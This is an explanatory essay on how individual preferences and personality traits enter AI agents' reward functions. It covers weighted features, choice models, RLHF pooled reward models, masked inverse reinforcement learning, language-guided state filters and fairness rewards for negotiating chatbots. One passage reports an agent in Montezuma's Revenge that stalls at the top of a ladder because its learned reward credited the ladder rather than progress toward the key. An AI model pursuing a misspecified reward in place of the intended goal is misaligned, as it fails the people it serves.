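# Individual preferences and personality in the reward functions of AI agents

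## What is a reward function, and where can a person's traits enter it?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation an artificial agent can reach, or to each combination of a situation and an action. The number measures how good that situation or combination is for some purpose, and engineers train or program the agent to collect the highest total it can. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error, and engineers now apply it to game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. Most reward functions describe a task, such as winning a game or moving an object to a shelf, but people differ in how they want a task done. Two owners of the same household robot may disagree about how closely it should pass them, and two users of a chatbot about how long an answer should be, without either being mistaken.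 Researchers have therefore looked for ways to include an individual's preferences in the reward. Some use the same mathematics to give an agent stable traits of its own, such as caution or concern for others.

The reward function for chess leaves little room for personal traits. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives a reward of 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other position. Players guard the queen because it helps them to win, so the function doesn't need a separate reward for keeping it. Van Roy thinks it is difficult and perhaps impossible to write a suitable function by hand for richer domains, where the number of states may be infinite. Carrying a cup of coffee across a room is one such domain, and people differ in how they would like it done.

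### States, actions and totals

A state describes the agent's situation, usually as a list of variables. For a robot arm, the list might hold the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning a joint by a few degrees. It leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some probability. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together are usually called a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the reward on a state, an action and the next state, and treats a reward on only a state and an action as interchangeable with it. If the action makes no difference to the reward, a reward on the state alone, r(s), is enough.

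The agent's objective is the cumulative reward, or return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of permanently entering a state without any reward, so γ = 0.9 means a 10% risk per step of losing all later rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

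### A mug, a laptop and two users

Several research groups use a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee as their test case. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that brings a mug down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm is doing the task incorrectly if it tilts the mug so far that coffee will spill, but it only goes against the person's preference if it carries the mug higher above the table than they like. The person has a reason to push the arm in both cases.

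Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, put a laptop into the scene and write the reward in the form that most of this literature uses:

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature, a quantity that a program computes from the state. Each w is a reward weight, which sets how much the feature counts and whether more of it raises or lowers the reward. Four features matter in the coffee scene: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, but the true weight on each of these is zero. A route's score is the sum of the rewards of its states, so one can add up each feature along the route and apply the weights once at the end.

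This example uses only the two distances, with invented numbers. Route A runs close to the laptop and route B close to the person. Each route has three steps, and the table gives the distances in metres, summed over the steps. Ana has unsaved work on the laptop and puts a weight of 0.8 on distance from it and 0.2 on distance from herself. Ben dislikes hot liquid near his lap and puts 0.2 on distance from the laptop and 0.8 on distance from himself. There is no discounting.

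| Route | Distance to laptop | Distance to person | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, past the laptop | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.46 | 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.24 |
| B, past the person | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.22 | 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.68 |

Route B is best for Ana and route A is best for Ben, although they agree about every distance in the room. They differ in how they trade one distance against another. Ana would give up as much as four metres of clearance from herself for one more metre of clearance from the laptop. The robot does not need to know that rate exactly, because if the two weights sum to one, route B is best for every user whose laptop weight exceeds about 0.45.

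A reward function that includes Ana's weights can still rank the routes when the furniture moves or the room is new. Storing only "take route B" would be simpler, but useless in those cases. Losey and colleagues make the same point about corrections. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table and the arm updates its reward, it will also pass closer to a second table.

### Where individuality can enter

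Weights are the most familiar place for a personal difference, but there are at least four others.

- The filter over states is a rule that decides which parts of a state, or which states, may affect the reward: in one scenario of *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the arm needs to avoid the laptop when it carries an open cup but not when it carries a closed one.
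- The weights set the trade between features that do count, as with Ana and Ben.
- The curvature of the reward expresses an attitude to risk: if a steady route delivers 64% of the coffee for certain and a fast one delivers all of it with probability 0.7 and otherwise none, a reward equal to the fraction delivered favours the fast route (0.70 against 0.64), and a reward equal to its square root favours the steady one (0.80 against 0.70).
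- The discount factor expresses patience: with a reward of 1 on delivery, a detour that lengthens the trip from five steps to ten costs a user with γ = 0.9 about 0.24 and a user with γ = 0.99 about 0.05.
- Terms for other people's payoffs express concern for them: if the owner's reward includes half of a guest's discomfort, the robot will take a route slightly worse for the owner in order to spare the guest a larger annoyance.

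The boundaries between these places are partly a matter of convention. A filter that removes the laptop has the same effect as a laptop weight of zero, so a filter is useful mainly when it depends on something else in the state, such as the cup's lid. Curvature matters even when there is no risk. In a linear sum, the second metre of clearance is worth as much as the first, so somebody who minds the mug only within arm's reach needs a feature that levels off with distance. These places can be told apart only if a designer has specified them separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses deep neural networks to learn rewards without hand-made features. Such a network may well encode a person's attitude to risk, but not as a single number that one could read off or change.

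Some traits fit none of the standard places well. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite two findings from psychology in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*: people react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, and they favour immediate rewards more than steady discounting allows. For example, someone may choose a poor coffee now over a good one in five minutes, but choose the good one if both are delayed by an hour. No value of γ reproduces that reversal, because the extra hour multiplies both values by the same factor. Modelling loss aversion requires a reference point, so the state would have to include what the person had expected to get.

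### Serving a person and having a personality

Suppose a robot always keeps its distance from people. Its makers may have estimated that Ben prefers this, or they may have decided to build a cautious robot. Nobody watching the robot in Ben's kitchen could tell which, and the reward function may be the same in both cases, including its weights. This is perhaps why writers so easily confuse the two aims.

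The two cases call for different behavior once Ana takes over the kitchen. A robot built to serve its user should now pass closer to the person and further from the laptop. Its earlier reward was an estimate of Ben's preferences, and evidence from Ben could have shown it to be wrong. A robot with a cautious personality should go on as before, because its reward is a design decision meant to make it cautious across situations and users. Ana may dislike that character, and her dislike may be a good reason to change it, but it isn't evidence of an estimation error. A designer can also combine both kinds of term in one sum, and must then decide how far the robot's caution may override the preferences of a user who is not cautious.

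The word "reward" has been used both for what an agent itself wants and for what a human wants. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's book on learning from human feedback, quotes an older account of the first kind, in which a learning system's rewards correspond to the drives that evolution hard-wired into animals. Christiano and colleagues place their method in a different framework, in which a human and a robot play a game to maximise the human's reward function. Lambert objects that engineers took methods from settings with one clear goal and now apply them where "many individual desires are reduced to a single function".

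### Learning a reward from imperfect choices

For an agent with a designed personality the engineers can simply set the weights. For an agent that serves Ana they have to find hers, and Ana cannot recite them. She can say which of two routes she likes better, though not with perfect consistency. A choice model is an assumption about how a person's reward produces such choices, errors included, and the usual one is

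P(A over B) = sigmoid(β[r(A) − r(B)]), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that a person picks A over B depends on how much higher A scores, multiplied by a coefficient β that represents the person's consistency, or "rationality". Ana's route B scores 0.76 higher than her route A, so she picks B about 68% of the time if β = 1, about 98% if β = 5, and 50% if β = 0. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a version for any number of options, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to β times its reward. The derivation assumes a person whose choices are good enough on average and otherwise as unpredictable as possible. The same formula covers demonstrations, corrections and switching the agent off.

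For pairs of options with β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert starts from the original form, in which every item has a positive strength p and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). An item of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the item's score, the probability becomes the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

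Since β multiplies the whole difference, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight. A person with mild tastes who chooses carefully can therefore make the same choices as a person with strong tastes who chooses carelessly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate β from choices without a known reward to calibrate it against. Guessing β is risky too. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful, which makes sense because the estimate then treats the person's mistakes as preferences.

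A single β is also a crude picture of how people err. Three refinements are worth knowing.

Christiano and colleagues assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature, so a person who was not attending to the laptop has a laptop β of zero. The formula multiplies β by w, so a zero in either has the same result, and the choices alone can't show whether the person didn't look or didn't care. Their robot therefore tells the person which feature to look at before asking. Horter and colleagues lower β for individual comparisons in which a language model detects a likely cognitive bias. They tested this on questions with a correct answer and on preference labels they had constructed to be mostly biased. It is unclear whether the method would work for tastes, since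 these have no correct answer and a language model might mistake an unusual preference for a bias.

Van Roy raises a different objection, about the scores that go into the formula. When the options are short clips of behaviour, the standard score is the sum of the rewards within each clip, but people also care about what a clip leads to. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key. By Van Roy's account, the trained agent climbed to the top and stalled there. People had chosen clips that showed progress towards the key, but the fitted reward function assigned the reward to the ladder itself. He and a co-author propose adding to each clip's score an estimate of the rewards that would follow it.

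### Pooled reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the choice model with a learning agent. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, an agent acts in a game or simulation, a program picks pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its scores until the choice model predicts those marks well. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted scores, which yields new clips to compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. The system adds up the scores within a clip without a discount factor. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes the person does not care when things happen within the clip, and that one could instead infer the person's own discounting.

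OpenAI carried the method over to general instruction-following in InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. For each pair the reward model's loss is

−log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response the labeller preferred and y₂ the other one. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. The language model then trained to earn a high score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response that of the action, and the episode ends there, so patience has no role in this reward at all.

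The formula includes the prompt and the response but not the person who chose. It is therefore a pooled reward model, which fits one reward to many people's choices as if they were one person. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split them into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. So the models had learned a standard that the labellers largely shared, though the same project had recruited all of them through a screening test. More than a quarter of the choices remained unpredicted, and the fitting procedure treats both carelessness and real differences in taste as noise. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the language model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers,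 rather than with human values in general.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* (2026) that almost everyone in practice still trains on pairwise choices, each reduced to one chosen and one rejected response. With β = 1, Ana picks route B 68% of the time and Ben picks it 36% of the time. If their choices are pooled in equal numbers, B wins about 52% of them, and the best single reward puts B ahead by 0.09. That reward implies near indifference between the two routes, which is true of neither user.

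## How can tastes be written as filters over states?

An owner who asks a robot for coffee expects it to ignore most of what is on the table, but owners differ in what they want it to ignore. A filter over states can capture these differences in three ways. A deleting filter removes variables the owner does not care about. A merging filter combines states the owner regards as equivalent. An excluding filter rules out states the owner finds unacceptable, so the robot plans only through the others.

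### What a filter can express

Deleting a variable from the state keeps the reward from depending on it. Suppose a third user, Carla, keeps nothing important on her laptop. A mask with zeros for the laptop's position represents this. When a neural network computes the reward from raw coordinates, the mask has an advantage over a laptop weight of zero, because the network has no single laptop weight to change.

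However, a filter that only deletes variables cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. Both care about both distances, so they have the same mask, and they prefer different routes only because they weight the distances differently. The mask also leaves out whether a person wants a distance to be short or long. "Stay close to me" and "stay away from me" both involve the positions of the mug and the speaker, so a robot with only the mask could not determine which was meant.

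*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the list of features after each typed correction and learns the weights from demonstrations. If a user writes "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX uses the correction only to identify the laptop as relevant and ignores "even further".

FLEX can also merge states. After a complaint about coffee near the laptop, it replaces distance to the laptop with distance to any electronic device, so the robot will keep the mug away from a phone too. In a simulated navigation test that called for only this kind of edit, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from the worst possible route (0) to the best (1). A method that can only add features scored 0.59, and one that can only remove them scored 0.70. Deleting is a special case of merging, since removing the laptop's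 position merges all states that differ only in where the laptop is. But not every merge is a deletion, because a robot that treats a laptop and a phone as the same kind of object still takes both into account.

Which states belong together depends on what the person is trying to do. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, give the example of somebody who packs a paintbrush for an art class. If the intention is to pack art supplies, then a paintbrush, a sketchbook and modelling clay are equivalent. If it is to set aside painting supplies, the paintbrush goes with watercolours and an easel, and the clay and the sketchbook become irrelevant. In their method, a language model infers the intention by comparing the person's demonstrations with default movements of the robot. When a new object turns up, the model matches it to an object from the training scenes that plays the same part, or else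 treats it as a distraction. The robot then applies its old reward to the substituted scene:

R_new(ξ) = R(f(ξ)),

where ξ is a sequence of new states and f replaces each of them with its counterpart from training. The reward R never changes, so all of the generalising happens in f. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this method predicted which of two routes the person would prefer more often than methods that matched objects by their appearance or their names. Those methods tended to confuse the paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush. Amin and colleagues warn that the language model may pick an unpredictable level of abstraction. That could matter a good deal for individual tastes, because somebody who guards a laptop may not mind at all about an old phone.

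An excluding filter does have a direction. Ana might forbid the robot to bring the mug within 0.5 metres of the laptop. Route A has three steps whose distances from the laptop add up to 1.2 metres, so at least one step is 0.4 metres away or less, and Ana's rule excludes the route. If Ben forbids anything within 0.6 metres of himself, the same arithmetic excludes route B. Each of them gets the route they like without using weights.

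One drawback of such a rule is that no amount of extra clearance from Ana herself makes up for breaking it. The rule also doesn't rank the routes it permits. And in a room so narrow that every route passes within half a metre of the laptop, the rule leaves the robot with no route, whereas the weights would still let it choose the least bad one.

### Filters from unexplained behaviour

People rarely list everything they care about, so the robot has to infer the filter. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) infers it from behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain. An earlier method asked a language model which objects matter for an instruction such as "throw away the can", and removed the others from the robot's view. Suppose a person demonstrating the task walks straight across a shirt on the floor in one demonstration, but detours around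 a drill in another. The instruction mentions neither object, so the earlier method removes both. The two scenes then look identical to the robot, and nothing in its view explains why the person took different paths.

Peng and colleagues' program detects this mismatch by searching for pairs of demonstrations whose paths differ by more than a set threshold, even though the filter based on the instruction makes their starting scenes the same. For each pair, it gives GPT-4 the instruction and a text description of both scenes, and tells it that the behaviour changed for an unstated reason. It leaves out the behaviour itself because movements are hard to put into words. GPT-4 returns several possible preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each. The program adopts the most probable one unless the probabilities are too evenly spread, in which case it asks the person. GPT-4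 then judges whether each object matters under the chosen preference, and the program sets the pixels of everything else to zero.

The robot learns by imitating the demonstrations on these masked images. This method has no reward function, and the filter limits what the policy can respond to. The example still shows how a filter differs from a weight. The mask for "avoid electronics" keeps both the drill and the can, and only the demonstrations show that the robot should pick up the can and walk around the drill.

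The evidence is mixed. In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested their method on nine common preferences, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or avoiding hot objects while sweeping. It tended to do better than the earlier method and plain imitation, but the advantage was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. After a demonstration of avoiding a drill, a real four-legged robot also avoided a laptop.

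They also studied personal preferences with 12 participants, using tasks such as picking up a favourite food. GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread on these tasks, as they should be, since it could not know anyone's favourite food. Participants found that stating a preference in a sentence took much less effort than selecting the relevant features from a list. Robots trained on those sentences also did better than robots trained with the earlier method, which asked people nothing. The language model's guesses therefore seem to help with common preferences, but the benefit for individual preferences came from asking people.

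### Masked inverse reinforcement learning

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a deleting filter to the reward itself. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward from demonstrations. The task is again to deliver a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's position, and one for the table's height. Each demonstration comes with an instruction ℓ, and a single neural network r_θ(s | ℓ) computes the reward of state s under that instruction, so it can serve people with different preferences.

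GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 variables and returns a mask m, with a one for each variable that matters and a zero for each that does not. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The obvious way to use the mask is hard deletion, which multiplies every variable by its mask entry before the network receives it. Hwang and colleagues prefer to leave the input whole and to add a penalty during training:

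L_mask(θ) = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)|

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to variable j. The factor 1 − m_j is one for irrelevant variables and zero for relevant ones. To take invented numbers, suppose the network gives a state a reward of −0.30, and moving the person by 0.4 metres changes this to −0.18. If the person is irrelevant to the instruction, that state adds 0.12 to the penalty. Moving the laptop may change the reward by any amount without a penalty. Training then minimises

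J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ),

where L_IRL is the usual loss of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is small when the demonstrated routes score well against the alternatives. The coefficient λ sets how much the mask counts against the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

The two ways of using the mask differ most when the mask is wrong. Suppose GPT-4o mistakenly assigns zeros to the laptop's position. Under hard deletion, the network receives the same input wherever the laptop is, so it cannot learn to avoid the laptop from any number of demonstrations. The penalty only discourages sensitivity to the laptop's position, and demonstrations that consistently steer around the laptop can outweigh it. Mistakenly assigning a one to an irrelevant variable does less harm under either method, because the network can still learn from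 the demonstrations to ignore that variable.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

In their simulations, Hwang and colleagues defined each person by their preferences over five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. For each feature, a simulated person wants more, wants less, or does not care. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the person who cares about nothing. These 242 people have only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different sets of relevant features. For example, 32 of them care about all five features and differ only in whether they want more or less of each.

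The tastes never differ in strength, because every weight is 1, −1 or 0. Ana and Ben both want distance from the laptop and the person, so they would count as the same individual in this test.

The researchers trained the network on 40 of these preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new routes. To do as well as a network trained with the penalty, one that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and one trained with hard deletion needed up to 33% more. With GPT-4o's masks, hard deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, as one would expect if some masks had removed variables that mattered.

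Real instructions are often vaguer than "stay away from the laptop". Hwang and colleagues also tried instructions that left out the object ("stay away") or the relation ("table"). They gave GPT-5 such an instruction with the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to explain the difference. Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. For training, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds, so the results that depend on it are probably somewhat inflated. The table shows the masks' precision (the share of kept variables that matter), recall (the share of variables that matter that the mask keeps), and F1, which combines the two.

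| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification mainly removed variables that did not belong in the mask. It did not improve recall, which matters most for hard deletion. Recall was perfect for clear instructions, but these figures come from just six preferences, each about a single feature, so they do not show how often GPT-4o leaves out something important when an instruction mentions four features.

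On the real arm, the researchers collected 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. They measured regret, the true reward lost when the robot picks its route by the learned reward instead of the true one. With the penalty and GPT-4o's masks, average regret was 44.8% lower than without masks. With correct masks it was 59.4% lower, so better masks would reduce regret further.

Two experts gave these demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, acting out preferences the researchers had assigned them. The experiment shows that the method can recover a specified reward from imperfect human movements, but it does not test real differences of taste. The FLEX study has the same limitation, because its 12 participants typed corrections to bring the robot closer to a target route they were shown. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues stated their own preferences, but only in writing and for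 imagined situations.

This gap in the evidence matters because the language models rely on common sense to find their masks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. If an owner wanted the mug kept away from the apple, the model would probably produce a mask that omits the apple.

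Asking the owner is one remedy. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) observes that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person who seems indifferent to a feature really is, and that more data may not resolve the ambiguity. Its robot draws the demonstrator's attention to the features in doubt and requests new demonstrations. But a language model can screen out features that look irrelevant to the task, and the robot doesn't ask about those, so an owner who cares about the apple might never be asked about it.

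### Do goals decide what counts as a state?

These methods all start with a list of variables or objects and then work out what to ignore. Standard reinforcement learning theory likewise defines states first and then assigns rewards to them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that states and rewards arise together from the agent's goal. The paper takes this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people class different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

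One example is a walk to a park by one of six routes. For somebody who only wants to reach the park, the six routes are equivalent and form a single state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the same routes form two states, those that pass a favourite café and those that don't, even though nothing in the town has changed.

The formal version begins with an experience, which is a sequence of observations and actions. Because outcomes are uncertain, a policy leads to a probability distribution over experiences. A goal g is a ranking of such distributions, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the two are equivalent, written A ~ B. The states are then the classes of equivalent distributions:

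S_g = Δ(H)/~

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over finite experiences. Amir and colleagues call these classes telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. A telic state is much larger than a state in the ordinary sense, since it covers whole courses of events instead of the situation at one moment.

Route B scores 2.22 for Ana, and so does a third route with summed distances of 1.9 metres from the laptop and 3.5 from the person (0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.22). Under the theory, the two routes therefore belong to the same telic state for her. For Ben they score 1.68 and 3.18, so they belong to different ones. Ana and Ben have the same mask but different telic states because they trade one distance for the other at different rates. A complete list of the outcomes that a person finds equivalent would reveal that rate, but not whether they want the distances to be large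 or small. Somebody who wanted the mug as close as possible to both the laptop and the person, at Ana's rate of exchange, would have the same classes as Ana in the reverse order.

If Amir and colleagues are right, a person's filter follows from their full ranking of outcomes. Anyone who knew Ana's ranking could work out which outcomes she treats as equivalent, but nobody could recover the ranking from those equivalences alone. Engineers would still have reason to estimate the filter separately, because an instruction can reveal it before the demonstrations have settled the weights. But they should discard it when the goal changes. Once Ana has backed up her work and no longer worries about the laptop, the old distinctions serve no purpose.

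Two policies will rarely have exactly equal chances of success, so Amir and colleagues count them as equivalent if their chances differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a policy that reaches the café 54% of the time is equivalent to one that reaches it 50% of the time and to one that reaches it 58% of the time, but those two are not equivalent to each other. Unlike exact ties, near-ties therefore do not sort experiences into separate classes, and a designer would need a further rule to draw the boundaries. The theory is also based so far on worked examples and a reading of earlier findings about the brain, and Amir and colleagues describe their neural predictions as speculative.

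### Is the division into states part of what a person values?

Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* gives a philosophical argument suggesting that, in human beings, the filter does not simply follow from the reward. It begins with an artificial agent for which the filter does. A designer who wants an agent to find its way out of hedge mazes can fix the reward first, and then choose the division into states that gives the best plans, allowing for the computation needed to use it. This division reflects the reward without adding anything to it. An agent that walks through the maze needs little more than a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs their height.

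Aronowitz argues that people are not like this. How people divide up situations contains information about their values that their current rewards do not, and this information comes from sources we can understand, such as language, culture and past commitments. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when somebody changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

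Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings agree with her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values something of her former life, and that the division into states is part of valuing.

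One may doubt the last step, because Masha's question could be a leftover habit that she would happily drop if someone pointed it out, and it seems odd to call that a value. Aronowitz has found no study that tests whether past values survive in this way. The argument also doesn't cover ideal agents, which would not need to simplify the world to plan.

In a second, stronger example, Hamza wants to protect birds but sorts windows into single- and double-glazed, although he knows the coating matters more to birds. If he always plans like this, he will often act as though he cared less about birds than he does. On a theory based only on his rewards, the cause would be a faulty picture of the world, which he ought to correct. On Aronowitz's view, he would be ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either his categories or his explicit values.

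The hedge-maze case seems the right model for a robot's own planning, where its designer can treat the filter as a tool that serves the reward. Representing Masha is harder. If the robot asks her what matters, it will drop the distinction between meat and dairy, but if it infers the filter from how she plans her meals, it will keep that distinction. On Aronowitz's account, neither result is simply an error. That is a reason to store the filter separately from the weights and to record whether it came from her words or her behaviour, so that Masha can decide which of the two to change.

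## How can a personality be written into an agent's own reward?

Designers who give a robot its own character can set its reward weights directly, but they still have to know which reward will make an agent curious or generous, for example. They also have to show that the agent has the trait in general. If engineers reward an agent for exploring and it explores, they know the training worked but have learned little about the agent's character. Behaviour that isn't part of the reward formula is better evidence, and so are the judgements of people who meet the agent.

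### Traits as the strengths of drives

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some participants in online discussions of AI safety suspect that these traits come from differences in the strength of basic drives. On this view, every human brain computes roughly the same rewards, for such things as novelty, company and safety, and people differ in how heavily each one counts. A designer could copy the arrangement with a weighted sum like the one Ana's robot uses for distances:

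r = w₁ · novelty + w₂ · company − w₃ · threat

Suppose investigating a noise in the next room would give a robot 1.0 units of novelty, no company and 0.6 units of threat, while staying put is worth nothing. With every weight at 1, investigating is worth 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the robot goes. Doubling the weight on threat lowers the value to −0.2, and halving the weight on novelty instead lowers it to −0.1, so either change makes the robot stay. An observer would call both robots cautious, although one is fearful and the other incurious. If 1.0 units of harmless novelty competed with a rest worth 0.7, the fearful robot would investigate because it still values the novelty at 1.0, while the incurious robot would rest because it values the novelty at only 0.5.

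A supporter of the drive-strength idea expects the same complication in people. People may vary along about 20 innate dimensions, and two people may be equally extraverted for different reasons. If so, no single weight in the brain corresponds to extraversion, and a designer shouldn't expect one in a robot.

The idea is supported mostly by its plausibility. Twin studies find that behavioural traits become more heritable as people grow up, which is consistent with people who have similar innate rewards gradually settling into similar lives, though other explanations are possible. The online essay *Emotions = Reward Functions* makes the bolder claim that emotions do for people what reward functions do for artificial agents. It argues that both evaluate how good a situation is, are necessary for any action, and determine what the agent learns to value. The essay proposes writing each emotion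 as a reward (surprise, for example, as the size of the error in the agent's latest prediction) and seeing which combinations produce human-like behaviour. It reports no experiments and describes itself as a conversation starter. Even if emotions and reward functions play the same role, that is weak evidence that they work by the same mechanism.

Psychology has a similar idea that is older and better tested. According to reinforcement sensitivity theory, people differ in how strongly they respond to signals of reward and of punishment. Psychologists usually link the system for approaching rewards to extraversion and the system for avoiding threats to neuroticism. In experiments, more extraverted people felt more energetic while pursuing a reward, but not more pleased once they had it. Extraversion is therefore not just a matter of experiencing every reward as larger. Doubling every reward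 in a robot would not change its behaviour, because the best policy would stay the same.

Computer models give some further support. The psychologists Read and Miller built a neural network in which behaviour arises from competing motives, and used it to simulate many people. When they applied factor analysis, which finds groups of behaviours that vary together, they obtained familiar structures such as the Big Five. So differences in motives can be enough to produce these structures, although human personality may have other causes.

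DeYoung (2015) distinguishes traits, which are differences in the parameters of evolved goal-seeking mechanisms, from adaptations, which are the goals, interpretations and strategies that a person develops in particular circumstances. Designers can apply this distinction to a robot: its weight on novelty would be a trait, and a rule that it must not explore when its battery is below 40% would be an adaptation.

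### Fairness in a negotiating agent

Social traits are easier to define exactly, because the rewards of other agents supply a quantity to compute with. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a formula of this kind in 1999, after noting that pure selfishness does not explain how people behave in economic games. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, used it as the reward for a negotiating chatbot:

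Uᵢ = xᵢ − a · max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) − b · max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's own score and xⱼ is its partner's. The coefficient a sets how much the agent loses by being behind, and b sets how much it loses by being ahead. The selfish version of the chatbot has a = b = 0, and the fair version has a = b = 0.75.

Suppose the agent can choose between a deal that gives it 7 points and its partner 3, and a deal that gives each of them 5. With b = 0, the deals are worth 7 and 5, so the selfish agent prefers the unequal one. With b = 0.75, the unequal deal is worth 7 − 0.75 × 4 = 4, so the fair agent prefers the equal one. The preference switches at b = 0.5. If the fair agent gets the 3 points instead, its reward is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, the same as for no deal.

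The formula can give a higher reward to a deal that leaves both sides worse off. In the task that Chawla and colleagues used, two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player values the items differently and can score up to 10. One person who negotiated with a trained agent got 10 points and left the agent with 7. The fair reward for that deal is 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, which is less than the 5 it gives for an equal split at 5 points each. A designer who wanted a generous agent would have to set *a*, which is 0.75 here, much lower or even to zero.

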